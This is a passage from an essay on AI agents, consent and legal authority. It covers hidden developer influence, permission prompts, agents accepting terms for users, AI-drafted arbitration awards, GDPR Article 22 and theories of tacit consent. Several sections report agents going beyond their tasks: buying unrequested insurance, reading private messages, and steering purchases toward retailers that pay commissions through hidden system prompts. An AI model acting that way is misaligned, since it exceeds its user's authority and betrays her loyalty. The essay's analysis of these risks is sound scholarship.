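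Several of these questions were still open in late 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal body, concluded in July that English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI. But the Taskforce's draft had excluded contract formation from its scope, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Merchants may try to settle these questions through their own terms. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reported that Target's new terms make customers pay when their agents buy the wrong thing. Such a clause can't establish that the customer accepted it, particularly if only the agent processed it.

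### Developers as shadow principals

Both accounts assume that the agent works for Dana. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that agency law overlooks the developers, who design the agent and keep influencing it while it supposedly acts for its user. She calls them its "shadow principals". Their influence is extensive and largely hidden, but incomplete, because the user still gives the instructions.

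The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it. The developer can put this instruction in a system prompt, which is text given to the model that the user never sees. Suppose the coffee shop pays Dana's provider $10 for each new club member. The agent may have joined the club because of her price limit or because of the commission, and she can't tell which. If a person buying for her secretly took such a commission, he would breach his duty of loyalty, and she could normally claim the money from him.

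Like developers, platforms and advertisers have influence, and Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term "shadow principals" broadly enough to include them. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the companies that train and host the models, and argues that current agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that human agents owe under American law.

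Developers can also use their influence to protect users, for instance by making an agent refuse to send money to an obvious scam. According to The Regulatory Review, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technical controls may restrain AI agents more strongly than the law restrains human agents. But a control helps Dana only if the developer chooses to use it for her benefit. Lee wants to keep agency law and adapt duties such as loyalty to cover developers. Dana would then at least have a claim if her provider had sold her membership, though she would still have to find out about the payment.

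### How people answer permission requests

If the agent had asked Dana before joining the club, she could have refused. Providers also have a legal reason to ask, since a confirmation screen gives the user a chance to correct errors. But commercial agents don't make supervision easy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests for approval and an automated reviewer that they couldn't see into and had little control over.

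Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. The company's experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research firm for a coding exercise, is better evidence. Each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

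The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, no sensible person wants a dangerous command to run, so the approvals are hard to explain unless the testers weren't paying attention or didn't understand the request.

Programmers report being rather more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checked each request called it "exhausting".

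Even a careful reader may learn little from a request that shows a line of code instead of what the code will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and uninformative requests in 31.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) put clearer questions to people outside the software industry. The study asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these extra actions.

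Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked them about the extras, they approved 67%. Yan cautions that the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because this group saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them. Even so, this group's rules let more unrequested actions through overall, though people had hoped that rules would provide firmer protection. The group's members still reported feeling in control.

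A user who reads that insurance costs $12 and says yes may simply want insurance. She knows what she is buying, so her approval is much better evidence of consent than a click on unread terms. Her approval is less useful for keeping the agent within its scope, because each extra can look sensible and still take the agent further from what she asked for. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, which suggests they are more attentive when a request means something to them.

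In August Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company has decent evidence that automated review is safer than asking tired users for approval. Unless the user has chosen otherwise, one AI system now proposes an action and another approves it.

### One permission and many acceptances

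Suppose Dana's agent buys something from a different shop twice a week, and each shop has terms of sale and a privacy policy. After a year, companies hold records of her accepting 208 documents, all because of one permission in November. If half the shops change their terms once and treat her agent's next visit as acceptance, that could add 52 or more acceptances.

These records are very weak evidence of what Dana wants. An agent that accepts whatever it must to complete a purchase will click "I agree" just as often for people who would object to a term as for those who wouldn't, so its click is no evidence of whether she would object. The provider's log might show that she authorised the agent to shop, but a single entry would show that as well as all 208.

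Delegated consent can still be genuine. An executive who asks an assistant to book a hotel accepts the hotel's usual conditions without seeing them, and few people find this troubling. She knows roughly what a booking involves, the assistant is loyal to her, and he would ask before agreeing to something unusual, such as a timeshare. Dana's permission can justify routine purchases in the same way. It is a much weaker justification when the agent accepts something she hadn't pictured, such as letting a shop's AI choose products and charge her for them.

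In that case one AI system has agreed that another may take over some of Dana's decisions. The same company could be on both sides. Suppose her provider changes its terms so that the agent may move money between her accounts, and announces this in a pop-up with a "Got it" button. The agent is using her computer at the time and closes the pop-up because it is covering the checkout page. If the agent's clicks count as hers, the provider's own software has accepted the provider's new powers on her behalf. Agency law has a better rule, under which a human agent normally can't make a deal with himself on his principal's behalf unless she knows about it and agrees.

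The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a discussion draft from US Senator Mark Warner's office, would address part of this problem by requiring users to expressly authorise the agents it covers, for a limited purpose, and allowing them to withdraw that authority. According to Warner's office, an agent would have to keep records of its actions and could not pass on its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent". Companies couldn't use their terms to waive these duties. The draft covers agents that deal with large online platforms, so it might not apply to a small coffee shop. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over who is liable when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority because of an error.

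### Consumer agents that refuse

An agent could also protect Dana from bad terms, since it can process all of them in seconds. The law professor Frank Pasquale and the law student Vanna Carter propose such agents in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*. Their agents would turn down objectionable terms without negotiating, because companies almost never negotiate with individual consumers. Dana would explain her views on privacy in a short interview, much as patients record their wishes about end-of-life care on a form. The agent would predict which requests for her data she would reject. The technology is plausible, because a 2019 system called CLAUDETTE, trained on fifty consumer contracts, already detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses.

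At present, a company can withhold its service until a consumer accepts long terms she hasn't read, even if she knows her rights. Pasquale and Carter consider how companies would respond if courts or legislators adopted Kar and Yu's approach and stopped enforcing unread text as a contract. They predict that companies would ask for the same rights in a few plain sentences. They doubt that most people would read even those, so they expect consumers to hand the job to agents.

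Companies would then supply their own agents. These might accept more than the user would like, play down the risks of a term, or collect her data under the pretext of explaining privacy policies. Trade associations could promote them, and app stores whose owners profit from data could rank them above stricter rivals. Consumers might learn to avoid the worst, but Pasquale and Carter think governments would probably have to step in. Governments could license agents, impose a duty of loyalty or fund public agents. The European Law Institute has proposed making agents disclose conflicts of interest, although consumers would probably ignore these disclosures as they do other notices.

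If loyal agents survived, companies could pay for consent. A bank might offer a small one-off discount to customers who let its app track what they do in other apps. Each customer might reasonably accept, while the bank gained a picture of their lives worth far more than all the discounts. Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could require companies to pay people at least 66% of the value of their data, though they admit that this value is debatable. In the last step of their scenario, companies hire experts to make the value look small. If the bank earned $90 a year from Dana's data, it would owe her about $59. If its experts attributed only $9 of that to the data, it would owe her about $6.

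Some retailers already use a simpler countermeasure and block other companies' agents. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (October 2026) reported that Williams Sonoma had banned AI shoppers from its website, except for its own assistant, Olive. Amazon also blocks outside agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), although its own "Buy For Me" feature shops on other merchants' websites. Retailers may have good reasons to worry about bots that make mistakes or use stolen accounts, but Dana can't send a strict agent to a shop that admits only its own agent. Pasquale and Carter expected this resistance and suggest that the law may have to require companies to let customers delegate access to their accounts.

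Their proposal also depends on Dana being able to refuse a term and still get the service. About half of the AI tools in Newman and Sawicki's study required arbitration, so an agent told to refuse it would rule them all out. Pasquale and Carter would forbid companies to cut off existing customers who reject new terms. With that protection, an agent that refuses too much would do less harm than one that accepts too much. Dana may miss a discount when the agent wrongly refuses an offer, but she can accept it herself when she finds out, whereas a wrongful acceptance gives the company a record of consent she never gave and leaves her to get out of the contract.

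## How contracts can give AI the power to decide disputes and entitlements

An arbitration clause comes closer to an agreement to be ruled than any other standard term that Dana or her agent might accept. It commits Dana to obey a decision about a dispute that hasn't happened yet, and until recently she could assume that a person would make that decision.

### Giving up a hearing for $20 a month

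Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, imagines a similar bargain with a government. A woman is about to start receiving disability benefits, and the state offers her an extra $20 a month if she signs an addendum. The addendum lets officials or their contractors search her social media accounts for signs that she is fit to work, and lets a machine-learning program decide whether she is. If the program finds her fit, her benefits stop and she can't appeal.

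American governments generally owe people due process, meaning a fair procedure, before taking away a benefit like this. Pasquale argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, this should include a chance to explain one's case, a decision by a human, reasons for that decision and a right of appeal. The woman would give up the human decision and the appeal, and the addendum doesn't guarantee that she could explain her case or be given reasons.

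In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a government can't escape due process by building weak procedures into an entitlement. Pasquale worries that a state could instead leave the benefit unchanged and offer people something in exchange for waiving their due process rights, such as money, faster processing for applicants who have waited months, or transport to medical appointments. Some such trades are already legal. Criminal defendants give up jury trials for lighter sentences, and several states let unions waive the due process rights of public employees.

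Suppose the woman receives $1,200 a month and the program wrongly cuts her off for a year. She loses $14,400, as much as the extra $20 a month would bring her in 60 years. The bargain is bad if the program adds more than a 1-in-60 chance each year of such a mistake, and she can't know whether it does. Pasquale cites a Michigan system that charged more than 40,000 people over unemployment benefits. 93% of the charges turned out to be wrong.

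Pasquale wants courts to refuse such deals even when the person is willing. An applicant in desperate need can't inspect the program and may not think far beyond the next payment. Her acceptance also affects other applicants, because once most have signed, officials may suspect the rest of hiding something, as employers do with graduates who leave their grades off a CV. Declining then becomes risky. He also thinks people are entitled to a judge who could one day be in their position and who knows what it is like to lose an income.

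This last reason is the most debatable, because a woman wrongly cut off by a sympathetic official is just as poor as one wrongly cut off by a program, and she might prefer a program that made fewer mistakes. The argument about suspicion applies however accurate the program is, because people who wanted a human hearing would still be under pressure to give it up.

Pasquale found no final court ruling on whether due process requires a human decision-maker. The constitutional guarantee binds governments rather than private companies, and courts have repeatedly held that it doesn't apply to private arbitration. Partly for this reason, Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, predicted that AI would flourish in arbitration before it did in the courts. Arbitrators already work in private and often don't have to explain their decisions. Horton also cites Judge Richard Posner's point that the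 parties can choose almost any procedure.

### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private arbitration in the United States, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool a major arbitration body had used to generate awards (arbitrators' rulings). The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which it amended on February 18, set out the procedure.

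Suppose a builder claims that a developer owes it $80,000. The builder files the claim online, agrees to the AI process and pays $2,500. The developer then has ten business days to agree as well. If the developer refuses, the builder gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for that. If the developer agrees, both sides "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision".

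The two sides take turns submitting arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days each time. The AI summarises their submissions, and they can comment on the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, but the association will replace the arbitrator if a party objects for a reason such as bias. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator considers the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to produce a legal analysis and a draft award.

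The draft gives brief reasons and can include damages, lawyers' fees and a division of the costs. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must normally sign the final version within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct typing or arithmetic errors but can't reconsider the decision.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or only signed it. The same page limits the service to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without live witnesses. The rules cover any two-party dispute on the platform, so the association could admit other kinds of dispute without changing the rules.

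The AI Arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's claims about savings were therefore based on tests and estimates. It advertises cases as 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, but Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported the association's estimate that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a 40–50% reduction.

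When the builder and the developer agree after their dispute has begun, their consent is about as good as consent to a judge can be. They know what the dispute is about, how much money is at stake and that an AI will draft the decision. Either of them can also insist on ordinary arbitration.

### From a building dispute to a coffee subscription

Bloomberg Government reported in February that the association expected to extend the tool to more complex areas such as consumer and employment law. In May, Quinn Emanuel said the tool was still open only to construction disputes, with other types expected later in the year.

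Nearly 80% of America's 500 largest companies already require at least some customers or workers to arbitrate disputes, according to *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton, 2025), which collected 582 arbitration clauses. Sheri Shelton, a delivery driver, sued Walmart for about $17.8 million on behalf of herself and 14,506 others. Before she started work, she had accepted a contract of nearly 8,000 words that contained one of these clauses on the company's delivery platform. Six months after she sued, a judge sent the case to arbitration, presumably as her claim alone.

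A company that wanted AI to hear such claims could require it expressly or, as Horton suggests, adopt an arbitration provider's AI rules by referring to them. The terms of the coffee club that Dana's agent joined already require arbitration and allow the shop to change them. Suppose the shop adds a term that the AI Arbitrator will hear all disputes, and announces the change in another email, which her agent files under "Promotions". Under the association's rules, people who agree to arbitration using the AI Arbitrator also agree to those rules, and so to the AI Arbitrator's preliminary decision. The shop could then claim that Dana had accepted an AI judge, although only software had processed the email.

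The current rules would give her some protection. If the shop brought a claim against her, the association would ask whether she agreed to the AI process, and on a plain reading she could still say no. But each case follows the rules in force on the day it is filed, and only the association may interpret them. The association could remove that question without any change to the shop's contract. Quinn Emanuel already lists agreement in advance as one of the two ways into the process.

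If Dana objected that the clause was unfair, the arbitrator might decide that question too. In Horton's collection, 78% of the clauses let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration, and the Supreme Court has allowed arbitrators to rule on the fairness of the arbitration agreement itself. A court would normally still decide whether Dana had made a contract at all. If it found that she had, an AI could write the first draft of the ruling on whether she had to accept an AI arbitrator.

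The association has built the system, opened it to builders and said it expects to expand. The new coffee-club term, the removal of the second question and the AI's ruling on its own powers are conjecture.

The association has reasons to be careful. A rival, the National Arbitration Forum, handled 214,000 debt-collection cases in 2006 and later agreed to stop after regulators discovered its extensive ties to the collection industry. The AAA then agreed not to hear such cases unless the consumer consented. Consumers are now suing it in Arizona, accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reported in November that the association had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. That may well be a good defence. It is also a reminder that the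 company usually chooses the tribunal for the customer.

The Federal Arbitration Act, which makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, may cover only human arbitrators. Horton argues that when the Act was passed in 1925, "arbitration" meant a decision by a "person". On this reading, federal law wouldn't oblige courts to enforce an agreement to accept a decision by AI alone, and each state could choose whether to allow it. A human arbitrator could use AI without losing the Act's protection, as long as they didn't treat its output as conclusive. The opposing argument is that the Act tells courts to enforce whatever arbitration terms the parties agreed to. In January the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

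Much therefore depends on how carefully the human arbitrator reads the draft. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it may be wrong. An arbitrator with a finished draft and five days to sign it has an obvious temptation to accept it. According to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article raises the question of how anyone could detect this without an obvious clue such as an invented citation. American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds and generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

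### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. A company may still make such a decision if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if EU or national law authorises it.

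Two of these exceptions depend on something the person agreed to, but a contract may not be an easy way around the rule. A sentence buried in standard terms would probably not count as explicit consent, and regulators read contractual necessity narrowly. A bank that receives thousands of applications may need software to sort them, but it can't make an automated decision necessary just by writing it into the contract.

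Even when one of these two exceptions applies, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she can also ask for an explanation of how the system used her data to reach its result. These rights come close to Pasquale's list, and a company can't remove them in its terms. The main difference is that a human may get involved only after the decision, and only if she asks.

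A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review of several drivers' dismissals had been little more than symbolic. European judges would probably also question whether an arbitrator who signed every draft unchanged had really reviewed them.

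Lawmakers have been loosening these rules or trying to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. British companies can now make most such decisions without consent or contractual necessity, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information, such as health records.

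A British lender's permission to automate loan decisions comes from Parliament, so the lender has less reason to ask each applicant to click "I agree." The applicant may face more automation than before, but the lender can't so easily say that she chose it.

### When refusing means going without

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that consent would seldom justify important automated decisions, even if a company asked for it properly, with a clear question and an unticked box. Like Abiri, they separate the right to hold power from how well someone uses it. For example, a person might manage her friend's money far better than he does, but that doesn't entitle her to take control of it.

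Consent could entitle her if the friend gave it knowingly and had a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt think people who face automated decisions usually lack the knowledge, the alternative, or both. Many don't know that a system is assessing them, and some would not understand it even after a good explanation. Others can't avoid it. A defendant can't choose another court, every lender in a market may use similar software, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so their consent is a weaker justification, especially for the services they most need. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes systems, which people can reasonably do without.

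They think automation needs new authorisation when it gives someone a new power, as when a court starts to rely on a private company's scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. An insurer that is already allowed to set its own prices doesn't necessarily need new permission to set them with software.

Lack of alternatives seems to weaken consent most when the party asking for consent is also the one that ruled out the alternatives. A patient with a tumour can still validly consent to surgery when it is the only treatment available. Her surgeon has to cut to remove the tumour, but a bank doesn't need an AI to judge complaints in order to hold someone's money. The bank could offer the account, which people need, without that condition.

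### A quick ruling instead of none

These objections can make the present system sound better than it is. A customer who wants $46 back from a website won't hire a lawyer, and her contract may bar her from joining a class action. She could go to arbitration alone, but almost no consumers or employees do. In one survey, employment lawyers took on 19% of the potential clients who were free to go to court and only 11% of those who would have to arbitrate. Without an AI-assisted ruling, many people with small claims would realistically get no ruling.

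People who do file together can face long delays. Verizon tried to stop the same lawyers from bringing more than ten related arbitrations at once. A federal court found that this limit would make some of the 2,712 customers with claims wait over 150 years, and refused to enforce it. Horton thinks AI could decide large groups of similar claims quickly without charging the company enormous fees. In 2024 he thought the technology was good enough only for simple matters such as debts. That estimate is out of date, because the AI Arbitrator now drafts reasoned awards in construction disputes.

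The benefit would depend on the price. The current $2,500 fee makes no sense for a $46 claim, so a consumer version would have to be far cheaper or make the company pay. Cheap arbitration would also weaken customers' bargaining power. Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 claims left it facing tens of millions of dollars in fees. If AI had decided those claims for a few dollars each, Amazon would have had much less reason to let customers go back to court.

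Companies that arbitrate often already tend to win more than those that rarely do, and Horton fears that they would learn to use an AI system to their advantage. The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one side's documents. If the association opened it to consumer cases, a company with thousands of similar disputes could test its arguments and reuse the ones that worked, while a customer with one dispute would gain little from such testing. Gorer raises the possibility of a two-tier system in which human arbitrators deliberate over large claims and AI handles small ones.

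A small claimant might reasonably prefer the lower tier to nothing. That is a reason to offer her the AI process once she has a claim, but it doesn't justify making her accept it when she signs up. If the process is as quick and fair as its supporters hope, the shop can wait to offer it until Dana has a dispute, such as a $40 charge on her bill for unwanted coffee. She can then compare a ruling within weeks with the trouble of ordinary arbitration, and her choice will be some evidence of what she wants.

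## Whether using something can count as agreeing to be governed

The argument for AI rule ends with the premise that consent to the whole confers authority. Nobody has ticked a box that says "I agree to be governed", so anyone who makes the argument has to infer that consent from how people use things. Defenders of the state have long similarly claimed that people agree to obey a government by living under it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he has spent his life in Athens and could have left. If this reasoning works for governments, it might also work for AI systems.

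### Locke's traveller

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can be subject to political power "without his own consent". But hardly anyone has sworn an oath to their government. Parents can't consent for their children either, since Locke held that a father's promises don't bind his son once the son has grown up.

John Locke argued that people can consent to government tacitly, by conduct or silence instead of words. In his view, anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. An heir agrees by inheriting land, a lodger by taking a room for a week, and a traveller merely by using the highway.

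Locke thought this kind of consent had limited effect. The traveller has to obey the law while he is on the road, but he can end that obligation by going home, and he becomes a member of the society only by an express promise. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, points out that the argument depends on the traveller's being able to leave, because staying is a sign of agreement only if people are free to go.

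Tacit consent also attaches people to a government that already exists. In Locke's account, the founders created that government by express agreement and limited its powers, since he thought people would be better off with no government than with an unlimited one. An AI company has no such founding agreement. On Locke's view, it could perhaps claim that people should follow its rules while using its service. A contract already gives it roughly that, which is far less than a right to govern.

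### Hume's sleeping passenger

David Hume's classic reply, in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), was that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person "imagines that the matter depends on his choice". Most people believe they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, so they don't see themselves as choosing anything.

He added that many people couldn't leave if they wanted to. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice about emigrating. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. It would be absurd to claim that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board.

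How well the comparison fits depends on the AI system. It fits poorly for someone who tries a chatbot for a week, because she chose to start and can easily stop. A woman whose benefits office has replaced its staff with a program is much more like the sleeping man, because she did nothing to bring the system into her life and would lose her income if she tried to avoid it. Dana's case is in between, because she chose her phone willingly but Google later replaced its assistant.

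Hume's point about belief applies to all three. A chatbot user may know that she can stop using it, but she thinks she is choosing a chatbot, and the question of who should govern her hasn't come up.

Dietrich argues that Hume doesn't refute Locke's principle. If Hume is right about the peasant, hardly any existing state has its citizens' consent, but a state might still need that consent to have authority over them. Hume thought people should obey governments anyway, because society couldn't survive otherwise. So his readers can conclude either that most states lack authority or that authority comes from something other than consent. Neither conclusion would help a company that relied on its users' consent.

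### Silence at a board meeting

Silence can sometimes be real consent. In a 1976 article, A. John Simmons imagined a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* sets out the five conditions that he thought such silence must meet:

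1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The last two rule out a chairman who makes anyone with an objection cut off an arm at the elbow.

Suppose Dana's chatbot company changes its terms and, like the companies Pandit and colleagues studied, gives her 30 days to accept them or leave. If it tells her the date, she knows how long she has. Closing an account is usually easy, and losing a chatbot is seldom a disaster, although switching may have become harder over the years. The company is most likely to fail the first condition, because a pop-up with a "Got it" button doesn't make clear that it is asking for her agreement. It could fix this with one plain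 sentence and a button for refusing. A careful company could therefore obtain tacit consent to new terms for a chatbot.

Defaults meet these conditions less well. Someone who has never opened the settings menu doesn't know that there is a question, so her silence can't be an answer to it. She can usually change the setting whenever she likes, so she has no deadline for objecting, and it is hard to say when her silence became final. Objecting may be easy if there is an off switch, but some Mac users complained that an update had removed theirs. Most defaults do meet the last condition, since little happens to people who change them.

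The third case is an AI system that runs part of public administration, for example by deciding who receives disability benefits. A government may give people a clearer chance to object than a company does, by announcing the plan, inviting comments and publishing a closing date. But officials consult people to get their opinions and can go ahead whatever the replies say, so nobody would understand silence as consent. Sending a comment is easy, but it won't exempt the sender from the system. If the only real way to refuse is to give up $1,200 a month or move abroad, the government has failed the last two conditions.

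If each applicant could choose a human official instead, with no delay or penalty, staying with the program might count as agreeing to let it decide that applicant's claim. At present, the conditions for consent are harder to meet the more power an AI system has over people.

Simmons concluded that few people, if any, have consented to their governments, even tacitly. He thought earlier philosophers had missed this partly because they confused consenting with approving. A person can give her neighbour permission to build a fence she dislikes, and can admire a politician without giving him any rights. Likewise, Dana's delight with her assistant doesn't authorise it to do anything.

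### The best case for consent by residence

Some philosophers still think that people consent to a state by living in it. Harry Beran argued in 1977 that adults with a modern education know that they accept full membership of a state if they remain there after coming of age, that a state is an association, and that members of an association have to obey its rules. He concluded that by remaining they take on a duty to obey. Many people never draw this conclusion, but Beran thought that their failure to do so was negligent and didn't cancel their consent. However, he believed that existing states needed reform before they could rely on such consent.

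*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) is the fullest recent defence of the view that living in a country can count as consenting to its government. Puryear tries to answer the objections that residents don't intend to consent, don't know that they are consenting and can't easily leave.

On intention, he describes a sign at a port in Barbados saying that anyone who entered the terminal was agreeing to a search. He read it and went in because he wanted to get to the town. He had no particular intention of agreeing to anything, but he could hardly have complained if an officer had searched him. He also imagines a host who tells his guests that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to pay towards the cleaning. A guest who heard this and then lost track of time still owes the money.

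Puryear thinks people can consent without knowing what they are committing themselves to, provided they ought to know. Simmons accepts that a man who orders a meal has to pay for it even if he doesn't realise this, as long as he has no good excuse. Puryear notes that educated adults understand that they come under a foreign country's laws when they visit, and argues that they should be able to work out that the same applies when they stay at home. Other definitions of consent are stricter. Joseph Raz's, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, requires a person to believe that her action will change someone else's rights or duties.

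On freedom, Puryear borrows another example from Locke, in which a man wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. He can't leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are like this man. Puryear guesses that fewer than ten per cent of Americans would rather live elsewhere but can't, and he agrees that those people haven't consented by staying.

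This is probably the most promising way to find consent to AI rule in everyday use. Most people like their phones and would keep them even if switching were easy. If Puryear is right that doing what one wants is enough, it doesn't matter how hard it is for them to leave.

But his examples depend on people knowing what they are agreeing to. He says he would have had a valid complaint without the sign in Barbados. People have understood for centuries that the law of a place applies to visitors, but there is no common understanding that using an AI assistant means accepting its rule. A user who has never thought of this isn't being negligent. A company could put up a sign, and such an understanding might develop in time, but neither can apply to the billions of acceptances people have already given.

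The locked room also raises a difficulty for Puryear's argument. Suppose whoever locked the door pushes a note under it that says, "By staying, you agree to obey me." The man stays voluntarily because he still wants to see his friend, but he would have stayed whatever the note said, and he had no way to refuse its terms. It is hard to believe that he now has a duty to obey. Puryear claims only that most residents willingly remain in their country, and concedes that they may not willingly accept its authority. Willingly remaining seems too little to create a duty to obey.

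It also matters who makes the offer. The host can charge people for staying late because it is his house, but a guest who made the same announcement would have no right to charge them. Critics say that a state can't attach conditions to living in its territory unless it already has a right to control that territory, which is what it needs to prove. A company is in a stronger position because it owns its service and can decide who uses it and how. But this right covers only the service, so owning a chatbot doesn't entitle a company to make obedience in other parts of life a condition of using it.

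### Consent as a presumption

*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) offers a more modest defence, reading Locke as a lawyer might. Davis treats tacit consent as a "reasonable (but rebuttable) presumption of actual consent". Similarly, if someone proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, a court may assume that it arrived unless the other side shows that it didn't.

On this approach, using a service may be a reason to assume that the user has consented until she indicates otherwise, though it isn't itself consent. That seems sensible in ordinary cases. For example, a café can assume that a customer who orders coffee agrees to pay the menu price.

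The presumption about letters is reasonable because most letters arrive. A presumption that users agree to the terms is much weaker, because people can't be expected to leave over terms they haven't read. People must also be able to rebut the presumption. Dana rebutted it for Apple Intelligence by switching it off, but she has nowhere to record an objection to government by AI in general.

Davis finds express consent chiefly in seeking to vote, which is a request for a share in making the laws. Subscribing to a chatbot gives a person no share in deciding how it will treat her or anyone else.

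### Why users can't authorise a system to govern others

Lazar, who defined power over others in *Automatic Authorities*, thinks some companies already govern. He defines governing as deciding on the rules of a community or institution, putting them into practice and enforcing them if necessary. A social network does this when it decides which posts to remove, and a chatbot does it in a small way when it refuses a request. Lazar asks who has the right to govern in this way, but he doesn't want to abolish the power, because people gain a great deal from these systems and somebody has to set the rules.

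Companies could answer that users who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) gives several reasons why staying doesn't give a company the right to govern its users. One, which Bietti also raised, is that one person's consent often affects others who never consented.

Suppose 10,000 people rent homes in a town, and a company offers them $10 a month to let its AI score them as tenants. The company explains the system perfectly, and 9,500 sign up. Local landlords soon rely on the scores and turn away most applicants without one. The other 500 are now under the system's power too, although they refused it. The 9,500 had the right to agree only for themselves.

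Even among the people who signed, many may not have given the company much authority. A renter who expects almost everyone else to join knows that landlords will demand a score whether or not she does. Signing shows only that she would rather face that system with the $10 than without it. Lazar thinks consent given for this reason can't justify the company's power.

Like Stone and Mittelstadt, he also requires a reasonable alternative. Since most people can't realistically give up digital services, the alternative has to be another service that is properly run. Someone who can choose only between two badly run services doesn't give either of them a right to govern her. And if one service is well run, it seems odd that its existence should give authority to a badly run one, which would benefit from its rival's efforts without governing any better.

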